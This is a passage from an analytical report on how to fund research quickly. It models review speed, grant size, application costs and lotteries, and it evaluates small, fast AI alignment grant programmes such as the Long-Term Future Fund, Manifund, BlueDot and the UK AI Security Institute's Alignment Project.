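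When the deadline is uncertain, the formula uses the average of H, provided that the shortest possible H is longer than the delay. A funder who sees an 80 per cent chance of two years and a 20 per cent chance of ten has an average horizon of 43 months. Slow review then comes out slightly ahead, even though fast review would be better in the more likely two-year case. This assumes that a month of research is worth as much in the ten-year case as in the two-year case, which is doubtful if more people will be working on the problem by then.

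Wrongly assuming a long horizon also does more harm than wrongly assuming a short one. In the main example, slow review never does more than 26 per cent better than fast review, however long the horizon, but it achieves nothing when only nine months are left. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend their capital when they don't know when AI will match people at most intellectual tasks. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) extends that model and finds a similar imbalance. Correcting a mistaken belief in a medium horizon when the true one was short raised the value of the spending by 40 per cent, while correcting the opposite mistake raised it by 20 per cent. These figures rest on Cook's best guesses in 2022, and they are about when to spend rather than how to choose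 projects.

The formula counts lost months as the only harm from waiting. Laboratories can also lose skilled staff when money is late, and *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (2024) studies this loss.

### How large each grant should be

A funder with a fixed budget also has to decide how many projects to divide it among. Suppose a project costs k to start, perhaps for equipment or for time to learn a method. Suppose also that a grant of x above k yields (x − k)^b, where b is below 1 because returns diminish, and that a smaller grant yields nothing.

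A budget of B pays for B/x grants of size x, so the total yield is (B/x) × (x − k)^b. The total is largest when x = k/(1 − b). At that size, making every grant 1 per cent larger raises the yield of each by 1 per cent, which offsets having 1 per cent fewer grants.

With b = 0.5, the best grant is twice the start-up cost, which is $40,000 if starting costs $20,000 and $1 million if starting costs $500,000. With the $20,000 start-up cost, a budget of $1 million pays for 25 grants of $40,000, which yield 3,536 units in total. The same budget yields 2,828 units if it is split into 10 grants of $100,000 or 40 grants of $25,000, and nothing if it is split into 50 grants of $20,000. Making grants too small therefore reduces the total yield more than making them too large by the same amount.

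Fortin and Currie's estimates of b in biology, about 0.4 for papers and 0.75 for citations, would make the best grant size 1.7 or 4 times the start-up cost. They didn't estimate start-up costs separately, so this is only a rough guide. The formula leaves out the time that applicants and reviewers spend. If that time is worth c per award, the best size becomes (k + b·c)/(1 − b). With a start-up cost of $20,000, b = 0.5 and c = $10,000, the best size rises from $40,000 to $50,000.

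In practice, the fixed cost k varies between people as much as between fields. A programmer who already has a salary and a computer may need almost nothing to begin, while someone who must leave a job and study for six months may need $50,000 before producing anything. A standard grant of $40,000 would suit the first person but run out before the second produced anything. The funder may never notice this problem, because people who expect the fixed cost to leave them with a loss don't apply, as *Government Expenditure on Research Plans and their Diversity* (2019) assumes in its model.

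The professors in Myers and Tham's survey leaned towards exploring new topics with smaller grants, whereas companies explore more after larger windfalls. The professors' response is surprising because researchers have already paid the start-up costs of working in familiar areas. For many professors, though, trying something new may cost less than expanding a project that already needs staff and equipment.

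### Effort wasted on applications

Applicants for a grant compete by spending time on their proposals, and most of that time goes into proposals that aren't funded. In *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, Myers (2022) gives a simple example in which ten equally good scientists compete for $100,000, and each one's chance of winning is their share of the total effort. If each chooses the effort that maximizes their expected gain, given what the others do, each spends time worth $9,000, for a total of $90,000. A lottery would have chosen an equally good winner without this work.

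Real applicants differ, and proposals help a funder to find the better ones. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) includes both effects in its model. In the model, scientists have ideas worth between 0.25 and 1, and good ideas are rarer than poor ones. A strong proposal is easier to write for a good idea. Scientists recover a third of the effort they put into a proposal, because writing sharpens their thinking, and the rest is wasted.

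If reviewers judge perfectly, everyone whose idea is above a certain value writes an equally strong proposal and wins, and everyone else stays out. The weakest winner has to work so hard that the effort cancels the whole value of the grant. Gross and Bergstrom's baseline figures then give these results per award:

| Share funded | Average value of funded research | Effort wasted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
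| 45% | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 4% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

As money becomes scarcer, the funded projects get better, but the effort wasted on proposals grows faster. Reviewers' mistakes reduce this waste, because scientists gain less from polishing a good proposal when the result is partly luck. If scientists also want grants for prestige and promotion, they put even more effort into proposals, and a very selective programme can do science more harm than good.

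In the model, a lottery's net gain per award depends on how many applicants qualify for the draw, not on how many win. If 45 per cent qualify and 15 per cent win, the average funded project is worth 0.66, compared with 0.81 in an ordinary contest with the same number of winners. But applicants waste only 0.38 per award instead of 0.63, so the net gain is 0.28 instead of 0.18.

Gross and Bergstrom didn't fit these figures to data, and their model describes established competitions in which applicants have learned how much effort is worthwhile. Two cases support its claim that the value of the grant affects applicants' effort more than the length of the application does. When Australia's health research council halved the length of its applications in 2014, researchers spent more time on them. Two NSF biology divisions moved in 2012 from two rounds a year to a single two-stage round, and the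 total workload hardly fell. Fast Grants' half-hour form may have avoided this problem because the competition was new and everyone was in a hurry. If it had run every year, applicants would probably have learned to spend longer on the form.

Myers questioned the assumption that most of the effort is wasted. Among 2,640 US professors who expected to spend time raising money, those who planned to do more of it did not expect to do less research, after adjustment for how much funding they expected. But 10 per cent more time on teaching, administration and other duties went with nearly 3 per cent less research. One possible explanation is that writing proposals produces useful ideas. In an earlier survey that Myers cites, scientists said that 38 per cent of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. However, the professors were forecasting their own time, and someone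 with an exciting idea may do more fundraising and more research.

The 38 per cent is close to the third that Gross and Bergstrom had assumed, so the disagreement is about how much society gains from that work. In Myers's simple model, a contest beats a lottery only if society gains more from an hour spent on an application than the applicant loses by spending it. The first few hours may well meet that condition, but the hundredth probably doesn't, which is a reason to keep forms short and limit what applicants can add. Myers also notes that in an emergency, the time applications take can reduce the value of the grant.

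The timing of a lottery may also matter. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* examined a German scheme that drew lots first and had reviewers assess only the applications drawn. It estimated that this lowered the economic cost.

### Whether lotteries protect unconventional work

Another argument for lotteries is that reviewers reject ideas far from anything they know. Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration* tested this with a computer simulation. Each square on a grid is a possible project, and its height represents how important the project's findings would be. Important projects form hills. Researchers hold grants for two to seven years, then apply to move to the best neighbouring square. Finishing a project uses up its value, and a major discovery makes similar projects less valuable but raises a new hill elsewhere.

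In the simulation, peer review can judge only projects within two squares of something researchers have already tried, and it funds the best of those. A lottery picks from all the applicants. Over 50 simulated years, the lottery led to more important findings than peer review on large grids, which stand for broad fields with thousands of possible projects. A mixture that gave half the money to the best familiar projects and half to a lottery among unfamiliar ones also did well. It still did better than peer review when reviewers could judge projects four or five squares away.

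Avin based the simulated reviewers' short sight on an experiment in which proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and much worse when more than 70 per cent were. The review by Guthrie and colleagues that Wang cites also found that the clearest documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work. But real reviewers aren't completely blind to unfamiliar ideas. In the simulation, all researchers are equally able and every project succeeds, so the lottery never funds someone who can't do the work. Rejected applicants leave the simulation, and newcomers with random ideas replace them.

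Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution Than Baseline Funding?*, changed that last assumption. Some newcomers in this model come from other fields with fresh ideas, and the rest start where an existing researcher is working, as a student would. Sakamoto compared a lottery with splitting the same money equally among everyone, each alongside competitive grants. When fewer than about a fifth of newcomers came from outside, equal shares did clearly better, because steady support kept people in the field long enough to cross from one hill to another. With more outsiders, the lottery did slightly better.

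Sakamoto acknowledges that equal shares may be too small to pay for any research. In the size formula, a grant below k likewise yields nothing.

The benefits of exploration also take time to appear. With equal shares and no outsiders in the model, putting 60 to 80 per cent of the money into competitive grants worked best in the short run, while 20 to 40 per cent worked best in the long run. The case for funding unfamiliar ideas is therefore weaker when the deadline is close, unless the familiar ideas are unlikely to work.

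*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that a funder who knows the probabilities never needs a lottery to get the best expected result. A lottery's expected value is an average over the selections it might make, which can't exceed the value of the best one. So if unfamiliar projects are worth funding, a well-informed funder could choose them directly. The proof assumes a fixed set of applications, so it doesn't affect Gross and Bergstrom's argument that a lottery reduces wasted effort.

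Lotteries can still protect a funder who doesn't know the probabilities. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant and the evidence can't show which is better. A funder who relies on judgment may be wrong every time this happens, for example because of a hidden prejudice. A funder who tosses a coin will pick the better one half the time.

### Harmful projects and lasting early choices

In all these models, a bad project at worst wastes money. Fast review is riskier if some projects do harm. If the average applicant's project in the speed formula is worth −0.5 a month instead of 1, the fast funder's choices are worth −0.15 on average and the slow funder's 0.20, so fast funding does more harm the longer its effects last.

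Few fields are that dangerous, but rare harms matter too. Suppose 19 projects in 20 each do 1 unit of good and the other does 10 units of harm. The average is then 0.45. A check that stops four in five of the harmful projects raises the average to 0.85, a gain of 89 per cent, compared with 26 per cent from doubling accuracy in the main example. A fast funder could send only the risky-looking applications to a specialist and approve the rest at the usual speed.

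The formulas also treat each grant as separate, although early grants influence later research. *A Quest for Knowledge* (2021) distinguishes myopic funding from forward-looking funding, which takes later research into account. In a young field, the first grantees train students, write the standard software and later review other people's proposals. This influence can be harmful. In Sakamoto's simulation, when all newcomers came from existing laboratories and a lottery gave out most of the money, researchers gathered around whoever had kept winning, even if the work there was unimportant. An early grant can therefore do much more good or harm than one would expect from its size, which is a reason to support several approaches at first.

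### Small first grants followed by larger ones

A first grant also gives the funder information. *Sequential Search with Planning* (2026) gives the example of an oil company that can commit to one, two or three stages of exploration at the start. Committing to one stage and expanding later has an expected net payoff of 52.5, compared with 42.5 for committing to two stages and 25.7 for three, because the company avoids paying for stages it may never reach.

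Suppose a research funder has $1 million and 100 applicants. It could use fast review to choose ten for $100,000 each, which produces 10 × 1.351 = 13.5 units of value a month. Or it could give 40 applicants $5,000 each for a three-month trial and give the best eight $100,000 each. If the trials raise selection accuracy to 0.6, those eight projects are worth about 2.03 each, or 16.3 in total, even if the trials produce nothing useful.

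With half a month for each decision, this takes four months in all. It beats a single round of fast review if the horizon is longer than about 21 months, and it beats the nine-month review for any horizon shorter than nearly ten years. The result depends on how much the trials improve accuracy. If they raise it only to 0.35, the advantage over a single fast round disappears.

*Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026) notes that the US government's small-business research programme normally pays for a feasibility phase first, and for development only if a project passes it. The paper also proves that when only the researcher can see whether a finding has arrived, tying pay to that information does not improve the contract. A funder may therefore do better to base the second grant on something it can check, such as working code or a dataset.

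*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) examines how a funder should divide a fixed budget for follow-up studies after a set of pilots. It argues for considering both how inconclusive each pilot was and how much is at stake. By that reasoning, an ambiguous result on an important question can deserve more money than a clear, promising result on a minor one.

Trials of $5,000 can work only where a newcomer can produce something useful for that amount. If a newcomer needs $20,000 before producing anything, 40 useful trials would cost more than $800,000, leaving less than $200,000 for the larger grants meant to follow.

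## What small, fast alignment grants have produced

The Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and BlueDot Impact, which specialise in small grants, have together made about 2,500 grants worth roughly $44 million. Most supported work on the risks of AI, though many paid for courses, travel, videos or events rather than research. As with Fast Grants, nearly everything on record about the results comes from the funders themselves.

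### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund was part of EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find ways to do the most good with limited money. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. The average grant was about $42,000.

The best-documented period of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantmaking is January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), who managed the fund, report that it made 327 grants totalling $12.16 million, with a median response time of 29 days. It funded 37 per cent of all applications, or half of those that passed a first screening. It was far less selective than Fast Grants, which funded about 4 per cent.

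The mean wait was longer than the median because a few applicants waited a very long time. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023) gives a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history. Applications had grown from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023, and most managers worked only three to ten hours a week on the fund, alongside other jobs. If nine managers (the number in mid-2023) kept those hours all year, they had between 1.5 and 5 hours for each application. Fast Grants reviewers spent a few minutes on each and answered much sooner. The delays therefore probably came from managers fitting applications around their main work, and a funder who wants quick decisions needs someone whose job is to make them.

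Bergal, who chaired the fund, had also replaced three fixed rounds a year with rolling applications. She thinks this greatly improved the fund's choice of projects, because people could apply whenever an opportunity arose. But the managers then had hundreds of separate deadlines to meet, and she eventually changed the application form to warn applicants that the fund might miss theirs.

### What became of 23 early grants

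The most systematic outside check of the fund's results is Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. At least two years after the awards, Sempere looked up 23 of the fund's grants from late 2018 and early 2019 and judged how each had turned out.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
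| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, met or beat expectations. Six others left too little trace to judge, so the true figure could be anywhere from 48 to 74 per cent. Those six were larger, at about $48,000 on average, compared with $30,000 for the eleven successes. The grants that clearly met expectations therefore made up only 41 per cent of the money.

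Sempere deliberately kept the review low-effort, relying on brief searches of Google and two online forums where people discuss AI risk, with little contact with the grantees. The review left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. When Sempere followed up with some of the grantees who had no visible results, a few turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a lack of visible results is weak evidence of failure.

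The table also rates grants against one person's expectations. A modest project can rate higher than an important one if less was expected of it, so the table doesn't measure quality in the sense used for other grants. Sempere kept most of the individual judgements private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk, so outsiders can't check them.

Sempere published assessments of two grants, neither of which funded research. Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, received $39,000. His nine videos in the following two years averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before, but Sempere didn't know how many viewers went on to work in the field. A community centre in Moscow received $50,000, and the organiser reported that the money had kept it open until it could support itself.

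Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. This fits the evidence on the pivot penalty, though 23 grants are too few to establish the pattern. A funder who selected for such experience would favour people who could afford to start without pay.

### What the fund's managers thought in hindsight

Some managers have since reassessed their own grants, including those to Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher who received $30,000 in 2020, $30,000 in 2021 and $31,500 in 2022. The fund then gave $115,411 to a team of five led by Turner to work on steering vectors, which change a language model's behaviour by adding to its internal activity. It also approved $220,000 for another year of his research.

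Oliver Habryka, the manager responsible, disagreed with Turner's choice of direction throughout, but still counts these grants as "probably among the best" of recent years because the work was good and produced more insight than Habryka had expected from that approach. Each small grant gave the fund better evidence for deciding on the next, so the series worked much like a trial followed by larger awards, though nobody had planned it that way.

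Habryka had less evidence for judging the work of Vanessa Kosoy, who received $100,000 for mathematical research on how learning systems behave. He had engaged little with the central theory, couldn't find anyone to explain it simply, and relied mainly on references. Even a specialist funder can struggle to judge quality in a field this small and varied.

How good a grant looks in hindsight also depends on what else the money could have funded. In March 2022 Linchuan Zhang felt "really good" about a $200,000 grant to Manifold, a forecasting website. By June 2023 Zhang was less sure, partly because money had become scarce, even though the team had done at least as well as expected. The fund had raised its standard at the end of 2022, and under the new standard it would have rejected 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year.

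In 2023 Giving What We Can, an outside group that advises donors, examined the fund and recommended it. The group's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* lists the quality of the fund's applicants among the main reasons. The evaluators had conflicts of interest, little expertise in the field and limited access to information. Their recommendation suggests that the fund was a sensible place to give, but it doesn't measure what the grants achieved.

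The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund closed it in 2026, mainly because they preferred to spend their time on other work. The fund's *Closing the LTFF* adds that many of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals and for-profit companies, were legally complex for the charity that ran it. The managers did not pass on the fund's name, because they thought its record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If they are right, even a good record would be weak evidence of how another team would do with the same procedure.

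### Manifund and the first money for Timaeus

Manifund uses regranting, in which a funder gives chosen individuals a budget and lets them make grants using their own judgement. Its regrantors have budgets of $50,000 to $400,000, and most are researchers or others who know the field well. Manifund can pay within days of a regrantor's recommendation.

By mid-2026, regrantors had made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. In the cycle that began in spring 2025, half of the 146 grants were for about $6,000 or less, but eight projects received over half of the $2 million awarded. Those eight included established organisations and a feature film about AI.

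Manifund's leading success is Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training (developmental interpretability). In August 2023 Timaeus was a plan for six months of research, and four regrantors gave it $143,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a larger funder, added $455,000 that autumn. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

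Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the first grant as if Timaeus had been a startup. Manifund credits Timaeus with $32 million, or 20 per cent of Resolution's money. That is 53 times the $599,700 Timaeus raised from all donors in 2023. At that multiple, Manifund's $143,000 would be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for all its regranting.

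The comparison with the budget depends on the 20 per cent estimate. Manifund calls this estimate conservative because roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus. At 10 per cent, the stake would be worth $3.8 million, less than the budget.

The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller fraction of it. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year, but doesn't reduce the first donors' share for the later sales. If the fraction were 20 per cent, each sale would leave earlier donors with 80 per cent of their previous share. After the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the first donors would have 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, of their original share.

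| Share of Resolution credited to Timaeus | Manifund's stake, by its own method | After dilution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3.8 million | $2.0 million |
| 20% | $7.6 million | $3.9 million |
| 50% | $19.1 million | $9.8 million |

A deeper problem is that Manifund's method counts the $160 million as a return when it is a cost. A startup's investors profit if the company sells something people want, but a charity's later grants still have to be spent well. If Resolution's research turned out to be worthless, the $160 million would be a large loss, yet the method would still show a 53-fold return. The grant is some evidence of quality, because a well-informed funder thought highly of the team, but it doesn't measure the value of the research.

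### How much the first grant changed

Manifund's staff have been more cautious about how much depended on the $143,000. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) writes that Timaeus would probably have received its other funding anyway, but that Manifund's grant let it start several months sooner and with more financial security. The Survival and Flourishing Fund made its larger grant within a few months, so the head start can't have been much longer than that unless the first grant helped Timaeus get the second.

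Manifund's support may have helped Timaeus win later funding. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, is "pretty sure" that it played a significant role, because other funders could see who was backing the project and why. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Hoogland in a research training programme and so knew things that an application couldn't show. A public endorsement from a respected specialist could well influence other funders. But Hoogland has good reason to be grateful to Manifund, which may bias his judgement, and nobody seems to have published the other funders' account of what persuaded them.

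Manifund argues that a few months can be very valuable. It cites a forecast, *AI 2040*, in which the leading AI company is only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates its research. That is a reason to care about delays close to that point, but starting a project three months early in 2023 helps only if its results are still three months ahead when someone needs them, or if other research was waiting for them.

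Regranting isn't always quick, either. Manifund co-founder Austin Chen recalls a "game of chicken" over funding Timaeus and Apollo Research. Everyone thought both organisations were obviously good, but each regrantor hoped someone else would pay.

There is little evidence on the research itself. Richardson reports that Timaeus and its collaborators have published numerous papers, and that the work has supported its central idea that sudden changes during training are important. But Richardson describes these opinions as low-confidence and admits to having only a shallow understanding of the field. An independent assessment of the papers would be more informative than any calculation based on later grants.

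### Manifund's other successes and its poor fits

When Manifund (2026) asked donors to fund its next round, it presented six successes, including Timaeus. Together, the six had received about $740,000, a seventh of the $5.1 million. An AI assistant had ranked the grants in hindsight, and the six were its top five choices and its eighth.

Manifund argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value even if most of its grants are expected to achieve little. That is true in principle if the successes are large and the grants caused them. But Manifund picked these cases after seeing how they turned out, and some projects in a fast-growing field do well whoever funds them. If one in twenty of Manifund's 201 projects would have done well without it, that would be about ten projects, enough to fill the list even if the grants made no difference.

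Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, is the weakest example of the six. Manifund acknowledges that Apollo had already raised $2 million elsewhere when Manifund gave it $335,000.

A much smaller grant is better evidence for this kind of funding. In October 2023 a regrantor paid the philosopher Rob Long $7,200 for five weeks of research on AI consciousness. Long would otherwise have spent that time applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out a welfare evaluation of one of Anthropic's models. The grant was cheap and we know roughly what Long would have done without it, though Long might still have returned to the subject later.

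Other researchers' use of the results is firmer evidence of quality. A $190,000 grant paid consultants to help write about 3,600 questions on biological, chemical and other hazards. According to Manifund, researchers now use these questions as the standard test of whether a model has "unlearned" dangerous knowledge. Two grants totalling $27,500 went to Joseph Bloom and to Neuronpedia, who later collaborated on tools for studying how models work internally. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools.

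Richardson also describes three grants that fitted the programme less well:

- Epoch AI, a research organisation, received $200,000 for a new test of advanced models. It already had large funders and kept the details confidential, and Richardson worried that the test might help companies to make AI more capable.
- The Center for AI Safety received $250,000 for a publication about AI. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, runs the centre, and Richardson thought that donors who admire its work could simply give to it directly.
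- SaferAI, which assesses how companies manage AI risks, received $100,000. Richardson thought that it might be growing too fast for its inexperienced leaders.

This is unusually frank for a funder, but these aren't reports of failure. Richardson was judging whether regranting was the right way to pay for the work, and the Center for AI Safety's publication was only two weeks old. Hendrycks objected to including it and suggested the hazard questions as a better example, because they were similar but had a longer record.

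Chen noticed that the poor fits tended to be large grants from a single, very busy regrantor to an established organisation with plenty of money. But two of the successes Manifund lists share some of these features. Hendrycks alone gave the $190,000 for the hazard questions, and Apollo was already well funded. So the pattern doesn't reliably predict which projects will do badly, though it may show where a grant is least likely to be needed.

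Richardson's review also includes one mixed result. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of alignment research, and two regrantors quickly gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000 and other donors $12,000, for a total of $26,000. The new edition got about half as many votes on LessWrong as the first, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Richardson would still have funded it, but one of the regrantors was less impressed.

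### BlueDot's Rapid Grants

BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, makes the smallest and fastest grants of this group. It offers up to $20,000. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and decisions take five days on average. Its *Rapid Grants* reports 1,362 grants so far, totaling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each.

BlueDot Impact's grant programme has grown quickly. Earlier in 2026, BlueDot reported 77 grants totalling a little over $50,000, an average of about $650. Most paid for computing time or access to commercial models, so that people taking its courses could test models, train small ones or repeat published experiments. BlueDot said this had worked and raised the maximum grant to $10,000, and later to $20,000. It now also pays for living costs, travel and events, and funds work on biosecurity as well as AI.

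BlueDot says that some of its most valuable early grants paid for things other than computing, which is what it usually funds. But it hasn't published an assessment of the whole programme, so we can't tell how many of the 1,362 grants led to a useful result, or how many recipients now work on alignment. The grants are well suited to people who have the time and skills for a project but lack a few hundred dollars for computing. Some recipients would have paid for it themselves, but the grants are small enough that the programme could afford to fund many such people.

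BlueDot, like Manifund, selects partly on personal connections and is more likely to fund people it knows through its courses and community. Knowing applicants gives it more information than a 15-minute form could, but favouring them makes the programme less useful to an outsider with a good idea.

A random sample of grants would be enough to evaluate the programme, and thoroughly evaluating every $3,200 grant would cost too much. BlueDot already requires a short completion report from each recipient. Checking 100 grants for two hours each would take 200 hours. If 30 per cent of them had produced something useful, BlueDot could estimate the rate for the whole programme to within about nine percentage points.

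BlueDot could also check whether small grants identify people worth funding further. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 84 awards to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, totaling $5.3 million and averaging about $63,000. As a simple start, BlueDot could compare the progress of recipients who had first received a Rapid Grant with that of the others, though the two groups might differ in other ways.

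### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI's programme was fast but not small. OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, offered $10 million for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced awards of $100,000 to $2 million for laboratories, charities and individuals, and one-year fellowships worth $150,000 for graduate students. Even the smallest award was more than twice the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

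OpenAI promised applicants an answer within four weeks of the 18 February 2024 deadline, and it invited people who had never worked on alignment to apply. The topics that interested it most included weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of whether a strong model can learn to behave well from a less capable supervisor. They also included interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems.

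OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, three months after the grant application deadline, and doesn't appear to have published an evaluation of its Superalignment grants. It's therefore unclear how many recipients were new to alignment or whether they stayed, which would have helped show whether large, quick awards bring good researchers into the field.

Neuronpedia, one known recipient, shows how hard it would be to trace results to any one grant. According to Manifund, Neuronpedia has received money from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund, OpenAI's programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another AI safety fund. All five could claim its tools as a success, though Manifund's $2,500 came first and may have mattered more than the amount suggests.

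### The slower Alignment Project

The Alignment Project took more time and made much larger awards. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, leads it with support from other governments, companies and philanthropists. It launched in July 2025 and announced its first awards in 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff assessed every application, shortlisted 101, and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderating board chose the final 60.

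UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports awards of £50,000 to £1 million. The £27 million total averages about £450,000 per project, enough to employ a small team for a year or more. Few of Manifund's or BlueDot's grants were large enough for that.

It may also be enough to interest established researchers from other fields. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who plan to study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems, and the physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who want to make the results of training more predictable. About 800 applicants competed for 60 grants, so an application was worth about £34,000 on average, several times the $7,600 for Fast Grants. Myers's work on how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics suggests that the larger amount should attract more of them, although many of the winners are applying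 methods they already know to a new problem.

It is too early to compare the quality of this research with that of research funded by faster grants. The project's careful selection may have led to better choices, and its help for shortlisted applicants may have improved weak plans, but neither benefit will be visible until the teams have had time to publish. The institute had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

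### What happened to the people who were turned down

None of these five funders appears to have published what happened to its unsuccessful applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down about 600 applications in the year to March 2023. Donors can't tell how much difference its grants made without knowing how many of the rejected applicants found other money and how many gave up. *The Grant Decision Boundary*, from the same fund, shows roughly where the bar was by describing applications the fund narrowly accepted or rejected. It fictionalises them to protect the applicants, so donors can't find out what those people did next.

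The fund's private records could support a study far more informative than a list of successes. Its managers gave applications numerical ratings and raised the rating needed for funding at the end of 2022, so some people with middling ratings received money early that year while others with similar ratings were turned down a few months later. An evaluator could compare the two groups' later work. The comparison would be imperfect because managers' standards may have drifted and public interest in AI grew quickly in 2023.

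The Alignment Project also has a natural comparison group for its 60 winners: the 41 shortlisted applicants it did not fund. But by the same arithmetic as for funding lotteries, comparing the two groups could reliably detect only an effect of at least about two thirds of a standard deviation, which is larger than one would expect from almost any grant. Several funders would need to combine their records to detect smaller effects.

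To do that, they would need a common measure of quality. Sempere judged grants against expectations, Manifund emphasises growth and later funding, and BlueDot reports the number and value of its grants. Citation counts would miss a lot of work, because alignment researchers often publish blog posts, software and datasets rather than journal articles. Funders could instead give outside specialists a random sample of work from several programmes, without saying who paid for it, and ask how useful each piece was. Each piece would need several judges with different views, because specialists disagree about which research directions are promising, as Habryka's view of Turner's work shows.

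About one in six of the Long-Term Future Fund's recipients in 2022–23 asked it not to report their grants publicly. Some may have had good reasons, such as working on sensitive policy questions. A sample of only the public grants could be misleading, so a fair evaluation would need confidential access to the rest.

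## How alignment funding in 2026 differs from the cases studied

The pandemic is the best-documented case of funders paying for research in a hurry, and many alignment funders think they are short of time too. But pandemic and alignment research differ in ways that affect how much a quick grant can achieve. The largest alignment funder also has far more money than the small-grant programmes had, and too few staff to distribute it.

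### Alignment compared with COVID-19 research

Far fewer people work on alignment than worked on COVID-19. In early 2020 thousands of virologists and doctors already had the laboratories and methods they needed, and by August 2021 about 720,000 people had published on the disease. In a reply to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser 2026), the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch extrapolated from earlier counts that about 1,400 people work full-time in all of AI safety. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, thought this too low because the earlier counts missed academics and company staff. Even ten times Abramovitch's estimate would be only about 2 per cent of the number who published on COVID-19, although many of those people presumably wrote one paper and went back to other work.

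A Fast Grant could usually fund work that a laboratory was ready to start, while an alignment grant often has to pay for someone to learn the field first. The pivot penalty suggests that newcomers' early work will be weaker. Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), wrote in March 2025 or earlier that its staff had been "somewhat surprised" by how few excellent projects were ready to start.

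The questions are also less clear than they were for doctors in 2020, who largely agreed that they needed to know which drugs reduced deaths. Alignment researchers disagree about what to study, and Coefficient Giving's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a call for technical proposals, covered 21 research areas. In the discussion under *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, was "probably pretty bad" for the field because the people working on it could have done something more useful.

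If Shlegeris is right, Timaeus and Neuronpedia, two of Manifund's leading successes, look much less impressive, since both work on interpretability. Because people agree so little about which projects are good, an alignment funder who reads applications quickly is likely to fund whatever fits their existing view of the field.

Some alignment results can be checked as fast as a drug trial, or faster. Researchers can test within weeks whether a monitoring method catches misbehaviour they planted in a current model, and a computer can check a formal proof. But they can't yet test a method on systems much more capable than people, and the usefulness of a correct proof depends on how well its assumptions match real systems. Making small first grants and expanding the successful ones, as the earlier funding models suggest, should therefore work better for monitoring than for research whose value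 depends on future systems.

Funding the wrong work did direct harm in the pandemic, when weak trials enrolled patients whom better trials needed. In alignment, it probably most often wastes researchers' time, but some projects could also help attackers or speed up AI development. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that the skills a model uses to find and patch security flaws can also help people exploit them. Proposals of this kind are the ones that should get the specialist check described earlier.

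The deadline is also much less certain. In 2020 people were already dying, so an earlier result was worth more. Nobody knows when AI will become so powerful that today's alignment research would come too late. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes how one team plans for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society profoundly, within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across different dates. This split seems sensible when the deadline could be two years away or ten.

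### Large grants in days or weeks

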